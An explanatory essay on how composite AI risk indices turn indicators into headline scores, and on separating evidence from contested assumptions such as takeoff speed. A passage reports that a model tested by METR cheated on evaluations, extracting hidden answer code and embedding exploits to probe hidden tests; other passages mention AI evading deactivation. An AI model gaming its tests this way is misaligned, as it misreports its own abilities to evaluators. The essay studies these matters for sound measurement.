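# How composite AI risk indices combine evidence with contested assumptions, and how to report their sensitivity

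## What a composite AI risk index is and how its number is made

A composite AI risk index is a single figure that summarises many different kinds of observations about artificial intelligence and the danger it may pose, such as test scores, spending on data centres, court cases and the laws in force. Each measured series in the index is called an indicator. The figure that the publisher puts first, and that newspapers repeat, is called the headline reading. Some publishers express it in points out of 100, others in minutes to midnight, letter grades or percentages.

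International bodies and research groups had long used composite indices to compare countries on matters that no single statistic captures, such as competitiveness or sustainability, before anyone applied them to AI risk. A 2006 review cited more than 160 of these indices. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced jointly by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The *Handbook* defines a composite index as individual indicators compiled into one figure "on the basis of an underlying model". It acknowledges that the choices that make up this model depend more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules. Of the ten steps it sets out, several concern checking and documentation, and the ones described below determine the number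 itself.

### From observations to one number

The builder first defines what the index will measure. "AI risk" could mean how capable the systems are, how much harm they have done so far, or how close people are to losing control of them, and an index of one is a poor index of the others. The OECD advises builders to start from what they would like to measure, not from the available data, and warns against mixing inputs with outputs. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. If the aim is to measure innovative performance, only the products belong in the index. An AI index that adds spending on chips to a count of accidents would mix inputs and outputs in the same way.

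The builder then chooses the indicators. Often the desired series does not exist and the builder uses a proxy, or a series starts late and the builder has to estimate the missing values. A subtler problem is that indicators can overlap. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Including both counts whatever they have in common twice. Yet the OECD does not conclude that one of them must be dropped, since two series can move together and still measure different things. When one new model tops several AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, the builder likewise has to ask whether those benchmarks measure different things.

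A count of court cases and a test score cannot go into one sum as they stand. The usual remedy is min-max scaling, which places a raw value v between a lower value L and an upper value U:

x = (v − L) / (U − L)

The result is 0 at L and 1 at U. In the OECD's worked example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, one indicator is the average number of years people spent at school. The lowest average was 7.1 years and the highest was 12. Finland's was 10, so it scores (10 − 7.1) / (12 − 7.1), or 0.59.

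For Finland, L and U are the values of the worst and best countries in the data. An AI risk index usually covers a single world, with no others to compare it to, so the publisher has to decide which state of affairs counts as 0 and which as 1. These fixed points are called anchors, and the upper one is typically a situation that has never occurred.

The comments under *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, a forum post introducing a website that tracks AI test results relevant to a takeover, show how open that decision is. One of the site's measures comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete half the time. The site set 100% at 8 hours. A commenter writing on METR's behalf replied that 8 hours would not be enough autonomy for a takeover and gave 40 hours as METR's "working lower bound", though the commenter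 hedged that phrase. If the scale starts at zero hours, a model that manages 4 hours would score 0.5 with the upper anchor at 8 hours and 0.1 with it at 40.

The score also depends on how values are spaced between the anchors. When a quantity grows by doubling, or when early gains count for more than late ones, a builder may take logarithms before scaling, as the technology index does for telephones and electricity. With anchors at 1 minute and 40 hours, the 4-hour model scores 0.10 on a linear scale and 0.70 on a logarithmic one.

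When the anchors come from the data, each new record high moves the top of the scale, and the builder must recalculate every earlier value to keep the series comparable. Fixed anchors avoid this, but a value can then exceed 1. Publishers also change the underlying tests. Globaïa's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* describes how Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, periodically revises its Intelligence Index and then re-scores all the models it had already scored, most recently in September 2026.

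Next the builder gives each scaled indicator a weight, which is its share of a total of 1. The Intelligence Index gives 30% to agentic work (tasks with many steps that a model carries out), 30% to general knowledge and handling long texts, and 20% each to coding and scientific reasoning. Builders can get weights from statistical patterns in the data, from opinion polls, or from experts who each divide 100 points among the indicators. Whatever the method, the OECD regards weights as essentially value judgements. The choice of weights can also change the result considerably. In the technology index, patents had a weight of 17% under one method and 9% under another. South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights but second with weights that experts set by comparing the indicators in pairs.

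A builder who chooses equal weights is still taking a position, because equal weights assume that every indicator in the index matters equally. They also give more influence to whatever the builder measured with the most indicators. If an index has five indicators of capability and one of harm, capability gets five-sixths of the total weight.

The last piece of arithmetic is aggregation. For scaled indicators x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, the weighted arithmetic mean is

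A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the weighted geometric mean is

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

If two indicators score 0.9 and 0.1 and each has a weight of one half, their arithmetic mean is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Their geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.3.

Suppose that higher scores are better, and that the security of AI laboratories scores 0.9 while the reliability of their models scores 0.1. The arithmetic mean lets the high score fully offset the low one, so the result is the same as for two scores of 0.5. The geometric mean allows much less offsetting. The OECD gives a more extreme example of two countries with four indicators each. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also rises most when the lowest scores improve. Raising one of the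 first country's 1s to 2 increases its geometric mean from about 2.1 to 2.5, while a one-point rise in one of the second country's scores increases its mean only from 6 to 6.2.

On most risk indices, however, a high value is bad, so a single safe indicator pulls the geometric mean towards safety. If two indicators show danger levels of 0.9 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.3, which is more reassuring than the arithmetic mean of 0.5. A builder who wants the dangerous indicator to dominate can convert both to safety values (0.1 and 0.9), take the geometric mean, and subtract it from 1, which gives a danger of 0.7. The same two observations can therefore yield 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and which is sensible depends on how the dangers combine. If harm requires both a capable system and an absence of safeguards, a low value on either is protective and 0.3 is defensible. If either is enough by itself,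 0.7 is closer to the truth.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if each indicator's contribution doesn't depend on the others. The OECD calls that assumption unrealistic for ecosystems, and cites laboratory work in which the combined harm to plants from several acidifying pollutants far exceeded the sum of their separate effects. AI capability and weak oversight probably also create more risk together than the sum of their separate contributions.

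The last step is to turn the aggregate into a headline result. The simplest way is to multiply it by 100. A publisher can also set cut-offs and assign grades, or convert the score into a date by extending its recent pace. For example, an index that stands at 40 and rose by 12 points in the past year would reach 100 in five years if it kept rising at that pace.

### Scores, clocks, grades and probabilities

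A score is a position between two anchors. For example, Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) has a score of 40.5 out of 100, where 0 is the state of things on the day ChatGPT launched and 100 is the point where AI would effectively be in charge.

A score of 40% means that the weighted indicators have covered about 40% of the distance between the anchors. It is not a probability, because the calculation doesn't estimate how likely the indicators are to cover the rest. The score could reach 100% without the event happening. In the discussion of *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the site's makers answered "Not really" when asked whether 100% would mean a takeover. The event could also happen at a score of 60% if the indicators had missed what mattered. And a publisher who moves the upper anchor changes the score without changing the risk, as in the example of the 4-hour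 model.

A probability, unlike an index score, refers to a stated event by a stated date. The probabilities that the event will and will not happen add up to 100%, whereas the 60 points left over from an index score of 40 are not the probability of anything. If a forecaster gives 40% to each of many events, about 40% of them should happen, and anyone can count afterwards.

Clocks are looser measures, which convey a direction and how urgent their keepers think the matter is. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947 and moved to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. A board of experts sets its hands after discussion, without a formula, and Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026) describes it as a call to action, not a prediction. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that critics have dismissed it as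 a stunt built on subjective assessments. The AI counterpart is the AI Safety Clock, which the business school IMD (2025) moved to 20 minutes to midnight, where midnight is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could do humanity significant harm. The clock had stood at 29 minutes a year earlier, but the minutes are not units of time, so a nine-minute move in one year does not mean that midnight is a little over two years away.

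A publisher that assigns a grade claims that something meets a standard or falls short of it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, gives AI companies letter grades. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* describes a similar method for countries, used in the AI and Democratic Values Index. That index awards a full point for each of 12 questions answered yes and half a point for each partial answer, then sorts countries into tiers by their totals. The tiers hide how far apart the scores are, because two countries half a point apart can land in different tiers while two with a wider gap can share one.

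Probabilities of AI catastrophe come mostly from asking people, and they tell readers little unless the event is defined. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Globaïa's *Faster Than Oversight* gives the panel's answer as 5% by 2100. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to each carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Unless the two groups disagree greatly, "catastrophic" in the second survey must cover much smaller events than the one in the first.

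### Why not leave the indicators apart?

A publisher can also stop before weighting and show the indicators side by side, as a dashboard. Some dashboards are also called indexes, so readers can't tell from the name whether a publication has an overall score. Of the nine AI indexes that Puerta Pereira compared, two have no overall score, including the best established, Stanford University's AI Index Report, which has 63 indicators. Globaïa's observatory, a dashboard on AI risk, opens with eight separate numbers and does not combine them.

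Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single number. Those in favour hold that a summary figure can capture something real and that the press and policymakers won't pay attention without one. Opponents would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The OECD takes no side but asks for transparency. A dashboard, which shows the indicators separately, avoids set weights but leaves readers to combine the numbers themselves, and most will do so by impression, with weights that nobody can inspect.

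The critics' objection has a partial answer for country rankings, because they can be compared with other data on the same countries. The builder of a technology index can check whether its scores correlate with income per head, and the OECD makes such comparisons one of its ten steps. A bank can go further and check its credit scores against the borrowers who later defaulted. An AI risk index describes a future with no past cases. No data exist on how often building advanced AI leads to losing control of it, so nobody can use past outcomes to work out the right weights or where to set the upper anchor.

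Some of the inputs cannot be observed. The research institute Epoch AI puts OpenAI's model o1 at 142.7 on its index of AI capabilities, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and more test results would narrow that interval. There are no such test results for how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. The dial for this speed in Globaïa's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* shows a range of expert opinion, from decades to days or weeks. Leaving this speed out of an index does not avoid making an assumption about it, because a publisher who projects a date from last year's pace assumes that the pace will hold.

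## Telling evidence from worldview assumptions

A composite AI risk index can combine a test score with a guess about how fast AI will improve itself, using the same arithmetic for both. A publisher who wants readers to tell evidence from assumptions has to sort the inputs before combining them, and it helps to distinguish four kinds.

Observed evidence is a record of something that happened, which people on any side of the argument could check, such as a log of which programming tasks a model completed.

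An estimated quantity is one that researchers infer from observations by a stated method rather than observe directly, with an error that more observations would reduce. An example is Epoch AI's capability score for a model, which has a 90% interval.

A contested parameter is a quantity that the index's reading depends on, that informed people disagree about, and that present data do not settle. The obvious example is takeoff speed, which is roughly how fast AI would go from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff speed is still a question of fact, and someone may turn out to be right about it. A worldview is a consistent set of values for such parameters that some informed group holds.

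A value choice concerns what matters, so no observation could settle it. One example is how many points an index should give to a 1% chance of human extinction. A sceptic in the forecasting exercise described below wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone else could agree with the 1% estimate and still call the risk tolerable.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on debates about AI risk in Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly sorts the two camps' premises into factual, causal, moral and definitional ones. Definitional premises are easy to overlook. Two people can agree on every observation and still report different numbers because they mean different things by "capable" or "catastrophe".

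### Three tests

Inputs do not come labelled, and publishers have an interest in calling their own assumptions evidence. Three questions help with the sorting.

One way to tell evidence from worldview assumptions is to check whether people who disagree about AI risk accept the same way of measuring an input. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept a count of completed tasks. Nobody has a way to measure takeoff speed, and a value choice can't be measured at all. This test covers only the measurement, so two people can agree on how to count lawsuits against AI companies and still disagree about whether lawsuits have anything to do with risk.

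One test for telling evidence from a worldview assumption is whether both sides expect a year of data to settle their disagreement. A year is a rough unit, chosen because publishers tend to revise indices about that often. Both sides have to answer before either has seen the data. Some ordinary quantities fail this test because they are slow to measure, so a failure is a reason to look further and does not by itself make something a contested parameter.

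One way to tell whether a disagreement comes from evidence or worldview is to see if it survives an exchange of evidence. If two people differ because one has read something the other hasn't, a long conversation should bring them together. If they still differ afterwards, they are probably interpreting the same evidence through different assumptions, although pride or misunderstanding can also sustain a disagreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. Asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Since people often keep their beliefs even in fields where they can run an experiment, a publisher shouldn't attribute every persistent disagreement to worldview.

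### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied something close to the third test to disagreement about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the exercise in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

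The researchers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had earlier put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, whom the researchers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left the population under a million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks to summarise each other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

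At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still more than a factor of 150 apart. Even the concerned group's fall was partly a response to the news. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk in the months after GPT-4's release.

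To check whether the two groups had misunderstood each other, the researchers asked both for the best arguments on each side. Each group's summary of the other side's arguments mostly matched what that side said for itself, which the researchers call moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of their disagreement. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed an exception. The first argument the concerned group listed for its own view was that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right, but the sceptics' account of the concerned position leaves this out. The omission matters because the sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong, so each side treated its opponents' outcome as the one that needed a long chain of events.

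Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided the field is. But it shows that a very large difference in probability can persist through weeks of well-organised, paid discussion.

### How much would the next few years settle?

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these, all resolving by 2030, and about an hour on each of four questions that were worded more carefully. For each question C, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely the catastrophe U would be if it was.

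From these answers the researchers calculated the value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty about U that a person expects to lose by learning the answer to C. With uncertainty measured as

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

the value of information is

V = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

and dividing V by H(P(U)) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the question would remove. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would go up to 28%, and if it doesn't she would go down to 15.7%. Using logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.217 now and she expects it to be 0.213 afterwards. The question would remove about 2% of it, and a question that does this much ranked near the top for the concerned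 group. If each participant could learn the answer only to his or her own best question, the median gain would be about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

A related measure shows how far an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best question on this score was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Take the pair whose result was the median, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

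| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their two estimates of a yes gives a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic measure that the researchers prefer, the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Most of the narrowing would come from a no, which would make Yael slightly less worried, while a yes would widen the gap.

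That 5% is easy to overinterpret, because it applies to a single question and nobody asked the participants what they would conclude if several surprising things happened together. Logic also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A person who puts the catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. And if one foreseeable event were going to bring two people's estimates together, they would probably disagree less already. Still, the participants did not expect any single observation available by 2030, then seven years away, to settle the matter, so the probability of an AI catastrophe clearly fails the test of a year's data.

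For anyone building an index, the useless questions are as interesting as the best ones. Six had no value to the median member of either group. Two of these were whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% or more a year to 2030, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. An index tends to include measures like growth and regulation because good data exist, but even impeccable data can leave both sides' views unchanged.

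One of the longer-run questions was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the participants disagreed about whether such growth would be evidence for or against a catastrophe. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, since it would mean very powerful AI. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because people would evidently have such AI under control. Four saw no effect. An index builder who counts rapid growth as a danger sign has therefore taken a side in this disagreement, even though economists on both sides would measure the growth the same way.

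### What lay behind the gap

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being, the groups disagreed mainly about timing.

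| Median probability of at least one bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in that whole period | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

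The sceptics expected such capable AI this century and then a delay of several hundred years. Some explained the delay by arguing that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that machines would master physical work much later than mental work. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and so lead quite soon to far more capable AI.

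Rosenberg and colleagues name four expectations as important drivers of the disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed human ability in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. This list is their interpretation of the forecasts and of what participants wrote, and they did not calculate how much of the gap each expectation accounts for.

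The researchers saw broader differences underlying these expectations about AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Some readers of the Institute's summary doubted that this greater trust in theory reflects temperament. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, because precedent doesn't support the prediction. That seems right, and it's a reason for a publisher to describe a worldview by the values its holders assign to particular parameters, without guessing at their psychology.

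### Looking for observations that would move someone

An index builder can use the same kind of questioning to choose indicators. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a systematic version of this questioning in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events leading up to a final outcome, in which each event, if it happens, makes the next one more or less likely by a stated factor. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each interviewee for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for earlier events that the interviewee thought at least 10% likely and that would substantially change that probability. They turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to resolve later. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise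 their view of the risk, and the researchers used these estimates to rank the questions by value of information.

Nine of 13 selected questions from the interviews were more informative than all ten popular AI questions taken from forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Learning its answer would remove an average of 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

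Another high-ranking question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something such as freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Both sides found such concrete harms informative. The experts also cared a lot, and more than the superforecasters did, about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, meaning that it reliably does what people intend.

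These results rest on quick judgements by eight people, all relatively sceptical about the risk, and McCaslin and colleagues describe the procedure as very laborious. A publisher could use a simpler version by asking a few people from each camp how each proposed indicator would change their minds. However, the observations that would change people's minds most are rare and dramatic, so an indicator built on them would stay at zero for years and then jump, perhaps too late to serve as a warning. Series that change every month would do little to shift either camp's views.

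### Eleven hours or 270

The definitions can be hard to apply to real measurements. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. This was difficult because the model cheated, and METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

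| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

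The most solid evidence here is what the model submitted in each run and whether the automatic checker passed it. METR's cheating flags are nearly as solid, because a second person with the transcript could check them, although outsiders mostly have to take them on trust. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The time horizon is an estimate, and the handling of cheating is part of the estimation method. Counting cheats as failures measures what the model achieves by permitted means, while counting them as successes measures what it can get past a checker by any means. Either is valid, and the choice is definitional because they answer different questions. Discarding the attempts adds a statistical assumption that the remaining runs are a fair sample of the whole. That assumption failed here because METR had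 no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

So the spread from 11 to 270 hours does not come from different worldviews. A person who expects a sudden takeoff and one who expects a slow one could agree on any of the three rules. They would probably also agree that they could learn more by repairing the tasks so that the exploits no longer work and running the model again. That would take much less than a year.

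The choice of rule affects an index. On a linear scale from zero to 40 hours, one of the anchors discussed earlier, the usual rule gives a score of 0.28, and the other two give scores above the maximum. It is also odd for a risk index to give a model a lower danger score because it cheated. A builder can keep the usual rule and add the rate of cheating as a separate indicator, though METR believes that the rate also depends on how the testers word their instructions.

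METR did judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, relying on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but an index should not treat it as a new observation. A publisher would be arguing in a circle if it chose 11.3 hours because that figure fits the trend and then cited it as a sign that the trend was continuing.

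### The case for keeping them apart

Suppose, then, that a publisher can sort most of the inputs. The argument for keeping them separate in the calculation runs as follows:

1. The reading depends both on evidence and on contested parameters.
2. Informed readers largely accept the same evidence, but they hold different values for the contested parameters.
3. A reader who rejects the publisher's value for a parameter can replace it only if the publisher shows what the evidence contributes without it.
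4. When the reading changes, readers need to know whether the world changed or the publisher's opinion did.
5. The publisher can combine the two at the end, so separating them sacrifices no information.
6. Therefore the publisher should first calculate an evidence score, from the observations and the estimates based on them, and apply the contested parameters in a later step that readers can see.

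The third premise follows from arithmetic. If a publisher multiplies an evidence score by a factor for takeoff speed and publishes only the product, a score of 60 could come from 40 × 1.5 or 50 × 1.2. A reader who thinks the factor should be 1 cannot tell whether the score should be 40 or 50. The same example supports the fourth premise. If the published score rises from 48 to 60, the evidence score could have risen from 40 to 50 with the factor fixed at 1.2, or the publisher could have raised the factor from 1.2 to 1.5 with the evidence score fixed at 40.

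One objection to the fifth premise is that two figures are harder to quote than one and will lose some of the public's attention. This is a real drawback in presentation, but the publisher can still put one figure first.

The second premise is the vulnerable one. The adversarial collaboration gives good support to the part about contested parameters, but the claim that readers share the evidence is less secure, because even the evidence score depends on weights, anchors and scoring rules that somebody chose. Philosophers of science have raised a more general version of this worry since the 1950s.

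### Value judgements inside the evidence

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

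Heather Douglas later extended the argument to steps that come well before any conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which showed tumours. Misclassifying a borderline slide could exaggerate the danger or conceal it, and which error is worse is a question of values. METR's staff face the same problem when a run looks a bit like cheating, because flagging it may understate what the model can do and letting it pass may overstate it.

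If Rudner and Douglas are right, an evidence score free of value judgements does not exist.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, and a scientist who declared it "safe" would be deciding for both uses. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 70% accepts the hypothesis that it is 70%, and has to judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief differs from accepting a claim about it, but a publisher who prints "70%" has made a claim.

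Gregor Betz (2013) offered a more practical defence. Scientists can hedge their statements until almost no risk of error remains, which leaves little need to weigh the consequences of being wrong. For example, they can report that something is possible, or that it follows if a certain assumption holds. Index developers can do the same by reporting conditional readings, each calculated under a stated worldview.

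Katie Steele (2012) had already raised a problem that hedging doesn't remove. Scientists who advise governments usually have to fit their beliefs into a standard form, such as a short list of likelihood terms, and when a belief falls between two terms they must decide in which direction to err. An index publisher faces the same problem in choosing which conditions to report, because it can show readings under three takeoff speeds but hardly under thirty. Leaving out the fastest alarms readers less but may deprive them of a warning, and the publisher can't determine by calculation whether that is a good trade-off.

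An index can still separate evidence from worldview assumptions in a more modest sense, by counting as evidence what the disputing sides both accept, even if it involves value judgements. If concerned and sceptical readers would both accept METR's way of flagging doubtful runs, it can stay in the evidence score. If one side objects, the publisher should take the rule out of that score and show it as a choice. The boundary therefore depends on who is taking part in the dispute, and it can move. An error that everybody shares could also remain in the evidence score.

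Steele's point about the choice of conditions stands, and a publisher can only make that choice less arbitrary. One way is to ask people who hold each worldview for their own numbers, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with the sceptics. Few people on the concerned side would have guessed the sceptics' answer of 2450 if nobody had asked them.

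## Takeoff speed as a contested parameter

Takeoff speed was one source of the gap between the concerned participants' date of 2045 and the sceptics' date of 2450. Assumptions about it can greatly change how readers interpret an AI risk index. Most of the disagreement about takeoff speed is substantive, but some is only about terminology.

### One history, several speeds

Measuring takeoff speed requires a start point and an end point, and writers on AI choose different ones. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) starts much earlier, when AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value,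 and ends when it could do all of them. Paul Christiano (2018) uses economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People who write about AI improving itself often measure from when AI has automated AI research to when it far exceeds human ability.

In an invented scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2028, all AI research in January 2031 and every cognitive task in July 2031. By January 2032, it far exceeds people at every cognitive task. World output doubles between 2030 and 2034, and first doubles within a single year in 2035.

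| Definition | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | January 2028 | July 2031 | 3.5 years |
| Automated research to far beyond human | January 2031 | January 2032 | 1 year |
| Bostrom | July 2031 | January 2032 | 6 months, "moderate" |
| Christiano | (four-year doubling) | (one-year doubling) | "slow" |

Two people could agree on every date in this history and still give an index builder different takeoff times, one saying six months and the other three and a half years. A builder who asks experts for "the takeoff speed" and averages their replies may be averaging answers to different questions.

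### What speed has to do with risk

Takeoff speed matters mainly because people need time to notice a problem, test for it and respond. A government that takes two years to write a rule can act during a five-year takeoff but not during a six-month one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI that speeds up its own development, adds that fast progress could turn a small technical lead into a large difference in power. A six-month lead makes a developer's AI about 1.4 times as capable as a rival's if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

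A slow takeoff has dangers of its own. More companies and governments would have time to acquire dangerous systems, and they would be under pressure for longer to cut corners on safety. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any sudden event. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need would shrink a little with each job AI took over. The large effects would also begin earlier in a slow takeoff because, as Christiano pointed out, AI would transform the economy before the most powerful systems exist.

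An index builder who multiplies risk by a larger number for a faster takeoff is assuming a takeoff speed and also assuming that speed is what makes AI dangerous. Someone worried mainly about gradual loss of control would accept the estimated speed but reject the multiplier.

### The feedback model

The standard argument for a fast takeoff is that better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. A simple model shows when this feedback makes progress speed up.

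Assume that AI does all the research on AI software and that the stock of computer chips stays the same. Software capability is the amount of useful research those chips can do in a month. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles.

For software capability to double, the cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each successive doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling the chips also do research twice as fast. The time for a doubling, as a multiple of the time for the previous one, is

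2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 2, the research needed grows by a factor of about 1.41 while the speed of research grows by a factor of 2, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. At r = 0.7, the research needed grows by a factor of about 2.69, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. At r = 1 the two effects cancel. If the first doubling takes one year, the model gives these times:

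| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable, and they take from 3.3 to 53 years across the four rows. All four rows are identical at the end of the first year, so an index with perfect data on the pace of progress up to then would have the same evidence in every case. Even the second doubling would barely separate r = 1.2 from r = 1, because the two finish it only about six weeks apart.

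One measure of response time is the 11 weeks METR spent inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026 to find out how fast its models were improving. In the example, the sixth doubling of software capability takes about nine weeks at r = 2, and later doublings are faster, so capability would more than double during an assessment of that length. At r = 1.2, each of the first ten doublings takes longer than 11 weeks.

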